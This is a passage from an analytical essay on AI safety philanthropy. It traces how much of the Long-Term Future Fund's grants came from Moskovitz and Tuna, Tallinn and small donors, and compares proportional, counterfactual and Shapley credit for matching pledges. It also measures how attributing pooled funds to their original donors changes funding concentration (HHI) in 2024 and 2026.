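McAleese attributes about half of the LTFF's 2022 funding to direct donations and 40% to Open Philanthropy. If the $2,583,000 was all that Open Philanthropy gave for that year, the fund took in roughly $6.5 million, including $3.2 million in direct donations. But it reportedly granted about $10 million, so at least $3.5 million must have come from earlier gifts, probably including Tallinn's $1,417,000. Open Philanthropy would then have provided 40% of the income but paid for only 26% of the grants. With McAleese's lower total for the period, that share of grants is at least 36%.

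Direct donations later fell. In mid-2023 EA Funds expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year, and blamed part of the decline on falling crypto and technology shares.

Some of the money from individuals reached the LTFF through another pooled fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, runs the Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. Since 2023 it has divided the fund's money between the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. A donor's money could therefore pass through two pooled funds before it reached a researcher. A compiler who saw only the payment into the LTFF might record Giving What We Can as an institutional donor, although the original donors are the members of the public who gave to the Risks and Resilience Fund.

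This money kept arriving after the LTFF announced its closure. According to Giving What We Can, gifts that the Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds, both of which plan a final round of grants late in the year. Later gifts will be held for new evaluations or go partly to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. They won't pass automatically to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can expects to evaluate in early 2027.

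### How much of the money was Moskovitz and Tuna's

The lists don't give the fund's balance from year to year, so a proper running balance is impossible. A rougher method is to assume that the LTFF spent each Open Philanthropy gift in the year it arrived, except for the December 2023 gift, which it spent in 2024. Using the best guess for each gift gives these results:

| Grants made in | Total | From Moskovitz and Tuna | Share |
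|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.7 million | None recorded | 0% |
| 2022 | About $10 million | $2.6 million | 26% |
| 2023 | $6.7 million | $3.1 million | 46% |
| 2024 | $5.4 million | $3.5 million | 65% |
| Other years | About $8.2 million | None recorded | Unknown |
| All years | $35 million | $9.2 million | 26% |

Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the fund's money probably rose a lot between 2021 and 2024, so an average over the life of the fund is a poor guide to any one grant. A $25,000 grant from 2021 had nothing traceable to them, while one from 2024 had about $16,000. These figures exaggerate the difference between years because part of each gift will have lasted longer than a year, but I'd be surprised if correcting for that changed which year had the larger share.

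For the life of the fund, the proportional rule is enough. The LTFF granted just under $35 million and had about $3.7 million left when it announced its closure, so it must have received about $38.7 million. This assumes that costs always came from elsewhere, which is only documented for one year. The three columns differ in what they assume about 2023:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
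| Gift for 2022 | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Gifts for 2023 | $3.1 million | $6.6 million | $9.3 million |
| Total given | $5.7 million | $9.2 million | $11.9 million |
| Share of the LTFF's income | 15% | 24% | 31% |
| Part of the $35 million in grants | $5.1 million | $8.3 million | $10.8 million |
| Part of the $3.7 million left over | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |

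The low column uses McAleese's $3.1 million as the total for 2023. The middle column adds the $3.5 million of matching money. The high column also includes everything from the February and May grants except costs, which is a ceiling because the EAIF must have received some of that money. The couple's share of the $35 million is slightly smaller in the middle column than in the table by year, because the proportional rule leaves some of their money in the final balance.

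These amounts cover all the fund's causes. If two thirds of every year's grants went to AI safety, as McAleese assumed for 2023, the middle figure for AI safety would be about $5.5 million.

The reported shares of "about 40%" and "about half" don't match any of the columns, and they can't describe the fund's whole life unless there were grants not listed above. Forty per cent of $38.7 million is $15.5 million, but Open Philanthropy's total would be only $14.1 million even if the LTFF had received all of the three 2023 grants, including the costs and the EAIF's part.

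Such missing grants are quite possible. About $27 million in the middle column is not attributed to Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn. Donations of $120,000 a month for nine and a half years would come to less than $14 million. Larger gifts during the boom in crypto and technology shares probably account for some of the rest, but grants after 2023 from Open Philanthropy or SFF might too, and Open Philanthropy doesn't publish all its grants. The known grants therefore support a share of at most 31%, but the real share could be higher.

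### Where the last $3.7 million went

When the LTFF's managers closed the fund, they split the remaining money between existing applications and longtermist projects (about $2.8 million) and a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund (about $0.9 million).

Most of the larger part goes through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the rest pays existing applicants through the LTFF's normal process. Habryka's tentative list of funders for the round included the LTFF at about $2 million, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the normal process. Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees for the LTFF to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka is a manager of the LTFF and founded the platform. The LTFF's $2 million should therefore fund $2 million of grants instead of about $1.9 million.

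Lightcone Commons splits the cost of a project among the funders who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving away. If every funder on the tentative list wanted the same $100,000 project, the LTFF would pay about $8,000. Under the middle estimate, $2,000 of that would come from Moskovitz and Tuna, in addition to the roughly $21,000 Moskovitz would pay under his own name.

With applicants' consent, the managers copied almost all the LTFF's applications into Lightcone Commons. They may also pass some to the Transformative AI Fund. One project could therefore receive LTFF money both directly and through Lightcone Commons. Both payments would be real, so a compiler should not delete one as a duplicate merely because the project and source match.

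The seed grant needs different treatment because the Transformative AI Fund is a pooled fund that will have its own donors. While the fund holds only the seed money, all its money comes from the LTFF's donors. Under the middle estimate, a $50,000 grant would include about $12,000 from Moskovitz and Tuna and $2,700 from Tallinn, with the rest from donors not named on any list. These shares will shrink as other donors give. If the fund raised another $2.7 million before its first grant, the seed would be a quarter of its money, and Moskovitz and Tuna's share of that $50,000 would fall to about $3,000.

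Even these figures are probably too high for Moskovitz and Tuna. The 24% is an average over all the fund's donors, but much of what the LTFF held in August 2026 must have arrived in 2025 and 2026, years for which it has no recorded gifts from Open Philanthropy. First-in, first-out accounting would credit the couple with nothing, because the fund had granted their 2023 money long before. A running balance would give a figure between 0% and 24% if they gave nothing after 2023.

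The transfer also changes how much of the money counts as AI safety. The LTFF had a broad remit. In late 2021, for example, it paid $250,000 towards a biology degree and $50,000 for a campaign to change how American cities vote. The Transformative AI Fund supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Someone who gave to the LTFF to reduce pandemic risk may now appear in a dataset as an AI safety donor.

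### The lists on which one dollar can appear

The money that Moskovitz and Tuna gave in May 2023 for the LTFF to regrant is in Good Ventures' list of grants. Good Ventures notes that grants Open Philanthropy recommended are also in Open Philanthropy's list, so the gift is listed twice before EA Funds does anything with it. The number of later entries for each dollar depends on where it went.

| Where the dollar went | Entries | Number |
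|---|---|---|
| To a researcher in 2023 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds | 3 |
| Through Lightcone Commons in 2026 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, Lightcone Commons | 4 |
| Through the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds (seed grant), EA Funds (grant to the project) | 4 |

The last two rows assume that EA Funds enters its transfers to other intermediaries in its grants database, and that Lightcone Commons publishes its grants. The Transformative AI Fund also plans quarterly reports on its grants, which would be a fifth place where the same dollar appears. A fiscal sponsor that publishes its payments could add another.

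The first two entries in each row are easy to match because they have the same title, date and amount. The others are much harder to match, because a $3,370,000 grant to "Effective Altruism Funds" looks nothing like a $25,000 grant to a researcher. The recipient's name also varies. Open Philanthropy paid EA Funds, sometimes via the Centre for Effective Altruism, while SFF's table lists the LTFF as the organisation and the Centre as the receiving charity.

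Open Philanthropy's grant labels also make the money harder to trace. It filed the December 2023 grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and described the earlier ones as support for growing a community, so a compiler who filters its list for grants on AI risk will miss all of them. About $2.6 million of the $4 million that McAleese counted for the LTFF in 2024 probably came from Moskovitz and Tuna, but the compiler will then have no link between that money and them.

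## When one donor's gift depends on another's

Of the $9.2 million that the middle estimate attributes to Moskovitz and Tuna, $3.5 million probably reached the LTFF only because other people gave first. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors. The proportional rule correctly attributes the $3.5 million to the couple, because it was their money, but the other donors can claim that their giving brought it in.

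"Whose money was it?" and "whose giving caused it?" have the same answer as long as donors decide independently. If A gives a fund $3 and B gives it $1, and neither gift depends on the other, then the fund would have $3 less without A. The answers differ when A gives more because B gave, as in a match, or less because B has already covered the cost.

### The 2023 match under three rules

EA Funds announced the offer in August 2023. It replaced a fixed grant and ran for six months, with a limit of $3.5 million each for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). Each fund needed $1.75 million from other donors to claim its full $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF claimed its full amount, for a total of $5.25 million.

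Proportional credit is what each side paid. Counterfactual credit, as Sempere (2019) defines it in *Shapley values*, is the value of the world minus the value of the world without that donor. Sempere argues that this measure goes wrong when several people are involved. Here, value means the number of dollars that reached the LTFF.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group achieves together. Imagine that the donors arrive one at a time, and write down how much the total rises as each one arrives. A donor's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival. For two donors, A and B, it is

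Shapley(A) = ½ × *v*(A) + ½ × (*v*(A and B) − *v*(B))

where *v* is the amount the fund would receive from those donors alone. According to EA Forum's *Shapley values*, the values always add up to the total, and donors who contribute the same get the same credit.

Suppose the other donors would have given their $1.75 million with or without the match. Without Open Philanthropy, the fund would have received only that $1.75 million, a loss of $3.5 million. Without the other donors, Open Philanthropy would have had no gifts to match, and the fund would have lost the full $5.25 million. Now suppose the other donors gave only because of the match. Then removing either side would have cost the fund the full $5.25 million.

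| Credit, in millions | Open Philanthropy | Other donors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $3.50 | $1.75 | $5.25 |
| Counterfactual, gifts would have come anyway | $3.50 | $5.25 | $8.75 |
| Shapley, gifts would have come anyway | $1.75 | $3.50 | $5.25 |
| Counterfactual, gifts came only because of the match | $5.25 | $5.25 | $10.50 |
| Shapley, gifts came only because of the match | $2.625 | $2.625 | $5.25 |

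The counterfactual credits add up to much more than the fund received. Each is correct by itself. Without the other donors, the fund would have received $5.25 million less. But both sides' credits include the same $3.5 million, so adding them counts that money twice, as does adding a foundation's grant list to that of the fund it supports.

The Shapley values add up to the total given, but they can look strange. If the other donors would have given anyway, they get twice as much credit as Open Philanthropy for giving half as much money. This happens because Open Philanthropy made its gift depend on theirs. If it had given $3.5 million outright, all three rules would have credited it with $3.5 million.

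The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. EA Funds had expected the LTFF to receive about $720,000 over the six months by default. If the other donors would have given that much without the match, Open Philanthropy's Shapley value is about $2.3 million and its counterfactual credit about $4.5 million. Even these figures may give the match too much credit, because EA Funds was also making a public appeal, in which Linch (2023), one of the LTFF's managers, described the funding shortage and the projects it was holding up. The EAIF had the same 2:1 offer but had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by the time the LTFF had claimed all of its match, so the offer alone was not enough to bring donors in.

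These figures all measure money that reached the LTFF. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in the EA Funds announcement that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to her organisation's other longtermist grants. If one counts money for all longtermist work instead, and the other donors would have given anyway, the match added nothing, because it only changed where the $3.5 million went. The other donors' counterfactual credit then falls from $5.25 million to the $1.75 million they gave, and the credits add up to a third of the money spent.

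The offer excluded funders who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the field, which probably ruled out Tallinn. Zabel explained that matching such funders could make the two funds more dependent on their existing major donors. In its table for late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends that Tallinn give the LTFF $761,659. Together with his two gifts from 2021, this brings his known total to about $2.9 million. If Open Philanthropy did exclude the 2023 gift, each dollar of it added $1 to the fund, compared with $3 for each dollar from a member of the public.

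### Conditional pledges

Tallinn's $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round is conditional too. Habryka has to get $10 million from other funders. The others on Habryka's tentative list had pledged about $14.3 million, about $4.3 million more than he needs. Only Moskovitz's pledge, about $5 million, is larger than that surplus. Without it, the other pledges would total about $9.3 million, and Tallinn's condition would not be met.

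If the condition is all-or-nothing, Moskovitz's counterfactual credit is $15 million, for a gift of $5 million. If Tallinn would instead match the other funders dollar for dollar, Moskovitz's withdrawal would cost only $0.7 million of Tallinn's money, so the credit is $5.7 million. And if the two anonymous donors, whose pledges are minimums, gave another $0.7 million between them, Tallinn's condition would hold without Moskovitz, whose credit would be just the $5 million. (The LTFF's credit is $2 million in all three cases.)

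Shapley values change less, but they still depend on the wording of the condition. With the eight funders treated separately and an all-or-nothing condition, Tallinn is credited with $3.5 million, Moskovitz with $8.5 million and the other six with $12.3 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz get equal credit for the conditional $10 million because it depends on both of them. The proportional rule credits Tallinn with the $10 million he pays, regardless of the condition.

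It is also hard to say what any funder would have done otherwise, because *Lightcone Commons* lets each funder respond when another changes its budget or priorities. The round closes only when all the funders approve their final grants. Recommendations are due by 23 October 2026, and the amounts are provisional until then.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes much smaller conditional gifts, called Matching Pledges. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an applicant that asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a 2:1 match on up to $50,000 of outside donations. If SFF recommends $100,000, the applicant gets $35,000 outright and has to raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000. In the 2025 round, Matching Pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million SFF recommended, including $1.392 million of the $1.607 million for the Machine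 Intelligence Research Institute. A compiler who records the whole $34.33 million as given may overstate the total by up to $9.71 million.

Counterfactual credit is especially odd when a matching pledge has a small threshold. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, has a 1:1 pledge of up to $26,000 from Tallinn and must raise $10,000 to unlock any of it. Suppose ten people give $1,000 each. Without any one of them, the others' gifts would total $9,000 and Tallinn would pay nothing. Each person can therefore claim credit for $11,000, and the ten claims add up to $110,000 for a project that received $20,000. The Shapley value is $1,909 for each of the ten and $909 for Tallinn, who paid $10,000.

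SFF goes further and counts other people's money toward the value of the pledge when it decides whom to fund. Its algorithm gives more weight to an applicant that asks for a match, using a "leverage multiplier" that includes the outside dollars needed to claim it. If an applicant claims the whole pledge and each dollar is equally useful, a 1:1 match has a multiplier of 2 and a match of $0.25 per outside dollar has a multiplier of 5. This treats every outside dollar as if the pledge caused it.

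But SFF also matches gifts that donors had planned before the pledge, and gifts from people who had never heard of it. The adjustments SFF names include one for the share of the pledge it expects the applicant to claim, but none for donations that would have come anyway. Tallinn's pledge therefore gets credit for donations it may not have influenced. Lightcone Commons has dropped the special weight and asks evaluators to treat a match as ordinary evidence of how much good a grant will do. SFF has kept its programme for 2026.

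Its rules exclude outside money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funder, and give the example of a donation from any entity that Tallinn funds. Taken literally, this excludes LTFF grants, although Tallinn supplied only a small part of the LTFF's money. Without some such rule, Tallinn could end up matching his own money. A commenter on the Lightcone Commons announcement raised the same problem for Moskovitz, whose money might arrive through Coefficient Giving and be counted as an outside gift that matches what he gives through the platform.

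### Splitting the cost of a project

In a match, one donor's gift brings in another's. When two funders want the same project, each one's gift reduces what the other needs to give. SFF and Lightcone Commons both handle this with versions of the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders state how much they would value another dollar for each project, and an algorithm uses those values to distribute the money. On Lightcone Commons, two funders split a project's funding in proportion to their budgets, but only up to the amount that both want it to have.

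Suppose funder P has $10 million to give and wants a project to have $100,000. Funder Q has $5 million and wants the same project to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so P pays $66,667 and Q pays $33,333. Q then pays the last $50,000 alone. If Q had dropped out, P would have paid $100,000 and the project would have lost $50,000. If P had dropped out, Q would have paid the whole $150,000 and the project would have lost nothing.

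| Credit for the project | P | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| Counterfactual | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Shapley | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Here the counterfactual credits add up to a third of the cost, because each funder was partly a backup for the other. P paid 44% of the cost but made no difference to the project. P's $66,667 left Q with that much more for the next project on Q's list.

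So "P funded this project" is misleading if it implies that the project needed P, even though P's money did pay for it. The amounts are also weak evidence of each donor's enthusiasm. If P's budget were $20 million, P would pay $80,000 and Q $70,000, making P the project's main funder even if nobody's opinion of the project changed.

The donors who pay for an early grant can also change after it is made. A funder on Lightcone Commons can give someone a budget for making grants between rounds. If that person pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget. The project has received $10,000 in total, and the round's funders have now paid it. Recording only the early grant would credit the wrong donors, and recording both payments would count the money twice.

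### When a large donor steps back

Linch wrote that before the match, an extra $1 raised by EA Funds could lead Open Philanthropy to cut its grant by $1 and spend the money on its other projects. Suppose Open Philanthropy wanted the LTFF to have $6 million and would cover whatever other donors didn't give. If other donors gave $1 million, Open Philanthropy would give $5 million. The proportional rule would attribute a sixth of every LTFF grant to the other donors, but the LTFF would have had $6 million without them. In effect, their $1 million would have paid for the next projects Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

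| Open Philanthropy's policy | What $1 from another donor adds to the LTFF | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tops the LTFF up to a fixed amount | $0 | $1 |
| Matches 2:1, limit not yet reached | $3 | $1 |
| Matches 2:1, limit reached | $1 | $1 |

Linch's statement is good evidence that substitution was possible, but not that it happened dollar for dollar. It appears in an appeal that used the new match as a reason to give, so EA Funds had some interest in making the old arrangement sound bad for donors. But Linch also wrote that Open Philanthropy supported the aim of letting people give in ways that its own grants would not offset. Open Philanthropy would have had little reason to support that aim if its grants had never responded to other donors' gifts.

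GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes two donors, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns of the other's plan, it has a reason to give nothing and support something else, so neither has a reason to be honest about its plans. GiveWell's answer was "splitting", in which a large donor pays what it considers its fair share of the gap and leaves the rest to others. The economist S. Nageeb Ali called this a defensible solution, according to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016). Splitting also avoids discouraging small donors, whereas "funging" (cutting one's own gift when others give) tends to discourage them.

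*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (Reflective Disequilibrium, 2016) argues, though, that splitting may only delay the problem. Suppose a large donor fills half of a charity's gap each year and the unfilled half carries over. An extra $1 from a small donor this year makes next year's gap $1 smaller, so the large donor gives 50 cents less next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on. If nothing else changes, the large donor eventually saves the whole dollar.

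Substitution also happens between two programmes with the same donor. In 2023 SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed Grants had set its own, to avoid giving too much to those who had applied to both. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was due $472,577 through Lightspeed and $404,000 through SFF. If SFF had gone first, the split might have been quite different, but all the money would still have been Tallinn's. Comparisons of what the two programmes funded therefore partly reflect the order in which they set their amounts.

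The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) provides something close to a counterfactual by simulating where another $5 million would have gone. The AI Futures Project, which had the largest recommendation in the round (about 6% of the money), would have received only $20,000, or 0.4% of the additional money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had 1.6% of the round and would have received $220,000, or 4.4%. A new donor who followed the simulation would therefore have added much more to METR than to the AI Futures Project, while a proportional split of the enlarged round would have suggested the opposite.

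### Credit for choosing the projects

Some people would object that all of these rules credit the wrong party. The donors delegated the decision, they would say, so the LTFF's grants are the LTFF's achievement, however the donors' gifts affected one another. This objection has considerable merit. Zabel wrote that the LTFF and the EAIF had often supported projects that seemed valuable to Open Philanthropy but that it had not found itself. She also asked readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. Linch reported that the LTFF received about 1,000 applications a year, and Open Philanthropy was paying the fund partly so that its own staff would not have to read them. Calling one of the resulting grants "Open Philanthropy's" would imply a judgement that nobody there had made.

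Lightcone Commons allows more delegation. Habryka estimates that, after an onboarding call, a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish a round in as little as two to three hours. The evaluator would then decide nearly everything except the amount.

The amount is a large exception, however. Open Philanthropy replaced the LTFF's fixed grant with a match, so the LTFF could choose among projects, but how many it could afford depended on what other donors thought of it. Its judgement was also less distinct from Open Philanthropy's than the argument assumes, since its chair also worked there. Linch did not expect the separation from Open Philanthropy to change the LTFF's outlook much, and he thought any particular grant he was highlighting had a fairly high chance of being funded in some form without EA Funds.

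The intermediary still belongs in the dataset, because the choice of project has its own column. The LTFF can get full credit for selecting a $25,000 project without being counted as a source of the money.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Whose money paid for the project? | What each donor paid, or the proportional rule for a pooled fund |
| Who chose the project? | Credit the intermediary or evaluator, in a separate column |
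| What would have happened without this donor? | Counterfactual credit, for one donor at a time and never added up |
| How should donors who needed one another share the credit? | Shapley values, with the assumptions stated |
| What would another $1 do? | Counterfactual credit for that dollar, including how other donors would respond |

Shapley values are a poor guide to the last question. In the top-up example, the other donors' Shapley value is $500,000, although their $1 million added nothing to the LTFF. A donor who used Shapley values to choose where to give could fund things that someone else would have funded anyway.

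Records can answer only the first two questions, and the others require a guess about what people would have done. For the LTFF's match, if we assume that donors gave only because of the offer, Open Philanthropy's counterfactual credit rises from $3.5 million to $5.25 million and its Shapley value from $1.75 million to about $2.6 million. A dataset should therefore use the proportional rule by default and add a note wherever a gift had a condition. For the LTFF's match, the note "$3.5 million, 2:1, claimed in full" would be enough for a reader to work out the other answers.

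## How attribution to original donors changes measured concentration

The proportional rule divides a fund's grants among its donors, which removes the fund from the list and increases its donors' shares. This can raise or lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. Attributing a fund's money to a billionaire who already heads the list raises the HHI. But a fund with 2,000 small donors appears in a grant list as one large donor, so attributing its grants to those donors lowers the HHI.

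### The formula

Suppose a list contains donors with direct shares *s_i* and one intermediary with share *m*, and all the shares add up to 1. Donor *i* supplied a fraction *w_i* of the intermediary's money, and these fractions also add up to 1. A donor who gives only through the intermediary has a direct share of zero. The formula works only for a net list, in which a donor's own row leaves out any gift to the intermediary.

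The HHI of this list is Σ*s_i*² + *m*². After the donors replace the intermediary, donor *i* has a share of *s_i* + *m*·*w_i*, and the HHI is

Σ(*s_i* + *m*·*w_i*)² = Σ*s_i*² + 2*m*·Σ(*s_i*·*w_i*) + *m*²·Σ*w_i*²

Subtracting the old HHI from the new one gives

Change in HHI = 2*m*·Σ(*s_i*·*w_i*) + *m*²·(Σ*w_i*² − 1)

The first term measures overlap between direct donors and the intermediary's donors. Σ(*s_i*·*w_i*) is the average direct share of the intermediary's donors, weighted by how much of its money each supplied. It is zero if none of them gives directly, and otherwise it raises the HHI.

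The second term corrects for treating the intermediary as one donor. Σ*w_i*² is the HHI of the intermediary's own donors. It can't exceed 1, so the second term is never positive. The term is zero if one person supplied all the money, and close to −*m*² if the money came from many small donors.

Concentration therefore rises when 2Σ(*s_i*·*w_i*) is greater than *m*·(1 − Σ*w_i*²). The right-hand side is always smaller than *m*, so for a small fund even a little money from a very large donor is enough to raise concentration.

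For example, suppose donor A has a direct share of 50%, donor B has 30% and a fund has 20%, for an HHI of 0.38. The result depends on who paid into the fund:

| Source of the fund's money | First term | Second term | New HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% from A, 40% from B | +0.168 | −0.019 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 equal donors who give nowhere else | 0 | −0.040 | 0.34 |
| One person who gives nowhere else | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
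| 10% from A, 90% from small donors | +0.020 | −0.040 | 0.36 |

In the last row, A is one of the fund's backers, but A's share is too small to offset the drop in concentration from attributing the rest to small donors. The two effects cancel when A supplies about 19% of the fund.

A donor's share rises by *m*·*w_i*, which is at most *m*. With several intermediaries, the rise is the sum of such terms, so it is at most their combined share. This gives an upper limit before any tracing. If the intermediaries on a list account for 5% of the money, a donor with 79% can't end up with more than 84%. The HHI can change by more than the share does. In the first row of the table, A's share rises by 12 percentage points and the HHI rises by 0.15.

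To attribute money through several intermediaries, one can apply the formula to each in turn, updating the shares after each one. The order doesn't affect the final HHI. If two funds have the same backer, attributing both to that backer raises the HHI by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the second fund's money is added to a share that the first has already increased.

### Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2024

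McAleese put AI safety grants in 2024 at $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4 million for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The formula would give the wrong answer if the $63.6 million included Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF. It probably doesn't, because *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves those gifts out of its chart, which McAleese updated with the 2024 figures. Open Philanthropy's last known gift to the LTFF was also in December 2023.

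McAleese reported that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022, so the next table moves that share of the fund's $4 million to Open Philanthropy.

| 2024 | As listed | After attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million (79%) | $65.2 million (81%) |
| SFF | $13.2 million (16%) | $13.2 million (16%) |
| LTFF, or its other donors | $4.0 million (5%) | $2.4 million (3%) |
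| HHI | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The first term adds 0.031 and the second subtracts 0.002. Open Philanthropy's direct share was so large that supplying about 3% of the LTFF's money would have been enough to raise the HHI. If the $63.6 million did include $1.6 million for the LTFF, the total would be $1.6 million lower, Open Philanthropy's share would be 80%, and the HHI would be 0.67.

The 40% is probably too low for 2024. On the middle estimate of the LTFF's income, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for about 65% of that year's grants, which brings their share of the three rows to 82% and the HHI to 0.70. If the LTFF spent Jaan Tallinn's late-2023 gift of $761,659 in 2024, attributing it to him would add only another 0.002 to the HHI, because his direct share was a fifth of Moskovitz and Tuna's.

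The choice of which funders to include changes the HHI more than any of this. McAleese also counted $10 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2024. Adding it as a fourth row lowers the HHI from 0.65 to 0.53 before any attribution. NSF was also an intermediary for $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If that gift paid for a quarter of NSF's 2024 awards, and isn't already in the $63.6 million, moving it to Open Philanthropy raises the HHI by 0.034. Moving the LTFF's 40%, which people usually worry about more, raises the HHI of the same four-row list by only 0.024.

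### The much larger field of 2026

As of 1 November 2026, Manifund expected the main funders to give about $1.85 billion over the year. Its estimates include Longview and the Astralis Foundation, two intermediaries that were hardly visible in 2024. Astralis is a British nonprofit that runs a pooled fund. Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from the German investor Jan Beckers.

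| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 5.4% |
| SFF | $64 million | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 2.2% |
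| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 1.1% |
| BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | $33 million | 1.8% |

With each funder counted as one donor, the HHI is 0.33. This is not comparable with the 0.65 for 2024, which covers only three funders. In 2026, the same three (Coefficient, SFF and the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund) have an HHI of 0.88.

Attributing the small funds' money to its original donors now has little effect on measured concentration. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give $23 million, or 1.2% of the total, so attributing all of it to Moskovitz and Tuna would raise their share by 1.2 percentage points. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows $2.0 million from its regrantors in the 2025 cycle, about 0.1% of the total. By comparison, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal for Coefficient's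 AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

The next table looks through one intermediary at a time. For every row except Coefficient's own, it counts Coefficient's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's.

| Intermediary | Assumption about its donors | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% from many other donors | −0.055 |
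| Coefficient Giving | 20% from many other donors | −0.105 |
| Longview | Many clients who give nowhere else | −0.012 |
| Longview | A quarter from Moskovitz and Tuna, the rest from many others | +0.018 |
| SFF | 54% from Tallinn, 46% from Moskovitz | +0.017 |
| Lightcone Commons | Same proportions as the tentative list of July 2026 | +0.005 |
| Astralis | 14 equal donors who give nowhere else | −0.003 |
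| Transformative AI Fund | All from Moskovitz and Tuna | +0.002 |

Coefficient Giving affects the result more than any other intermediary. Because its share is so large, each 1% of its money that comes from other donors lowers the HHI by almost 0.006. The 20% in the table is roughly the share of Coefficient's 2025 giving to all causes that came from other donors. Nobody has published the share for AI, which is probably lower.

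In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had one funder, Tallinn, so replacing its name with his would have left the HHI unchanged unless he had another row on the list. In the main round of 2026, Moskovitz joined him and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended. Attributing SFF's 3.5% of the field to its donors now raises measured concentration, even though the fund depends less on one person than it did before.

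The figures for Astralis and Lightcone Commons are rougher. Astralis says it has "well over a dozen" donors, none dominant, which the table represents as 14 equal donors. Lightcone Commons' first round is now likely to distribute about $45 million, but the tentative list totaled a little over $24 million. According to its website, funders can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance, so the final proportions could be quite different. Even if Moskovitz supplied half of the $45 million, the HHI would rise by only about 0.013.

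Looking through Coefficient, SFF, Lightcone Commons and Astralis together, and leaving every other funder under its own name, gives these results:

| Treatment | Largest donor's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| As listed, with Coefficient as one donor | 54% | 0.33 |
| Look-through, all of Coefficient's money from Moskovitz and Tuna | 56% | 0.35 |
| Look-through, 10% of Coefficient's money from others | 51% | 0.29 |
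| Look-through, 20% of Coefficient's money from others | 45% | 0.24 |

Whether attribution raises or lowers measured concentration therefore depends on how much of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from other donors, which is unpublished. The break-even point is about $32 million, or 3%. If other donors supply more than that, and each gives a small part of it, the field is less concentrated than the list of funders suggests. Coefficient asks for at least $250,000 a year from donors who want to work with it, so it would take about 130 donors giving that minimum to reach $32 million.

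The HHI of 0.35 is also based on the assumption that Coefficient's $1 billion excludes what Moskovitz gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons. If the $1 billion includes that money, the total is about $39 million too high, and the HHI after attribution is 0.34.

### Errors in the rows themselves

Some of the inputs are less certain than the attribution. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By autumn, its grants database showed $287 million for 2026 in the two relevant funds. Manifund names three large grants missing from the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Adding these gives about $527 million, though some of it is for later years. Using this figure instead of the $1 billion, Coefficient's share is 38% and the HHI is 0.21. Coefficient's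 outside donors would still change the result more than SFF's would if they supply at least a tenth of Coefficient's money.

The $527 million is probably too low for the whole year, since Coefficient doesn't publish every grant and the year isn't over. The $1 billion could be too high. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes staff time as the main thing preventing the organisation from scaling.

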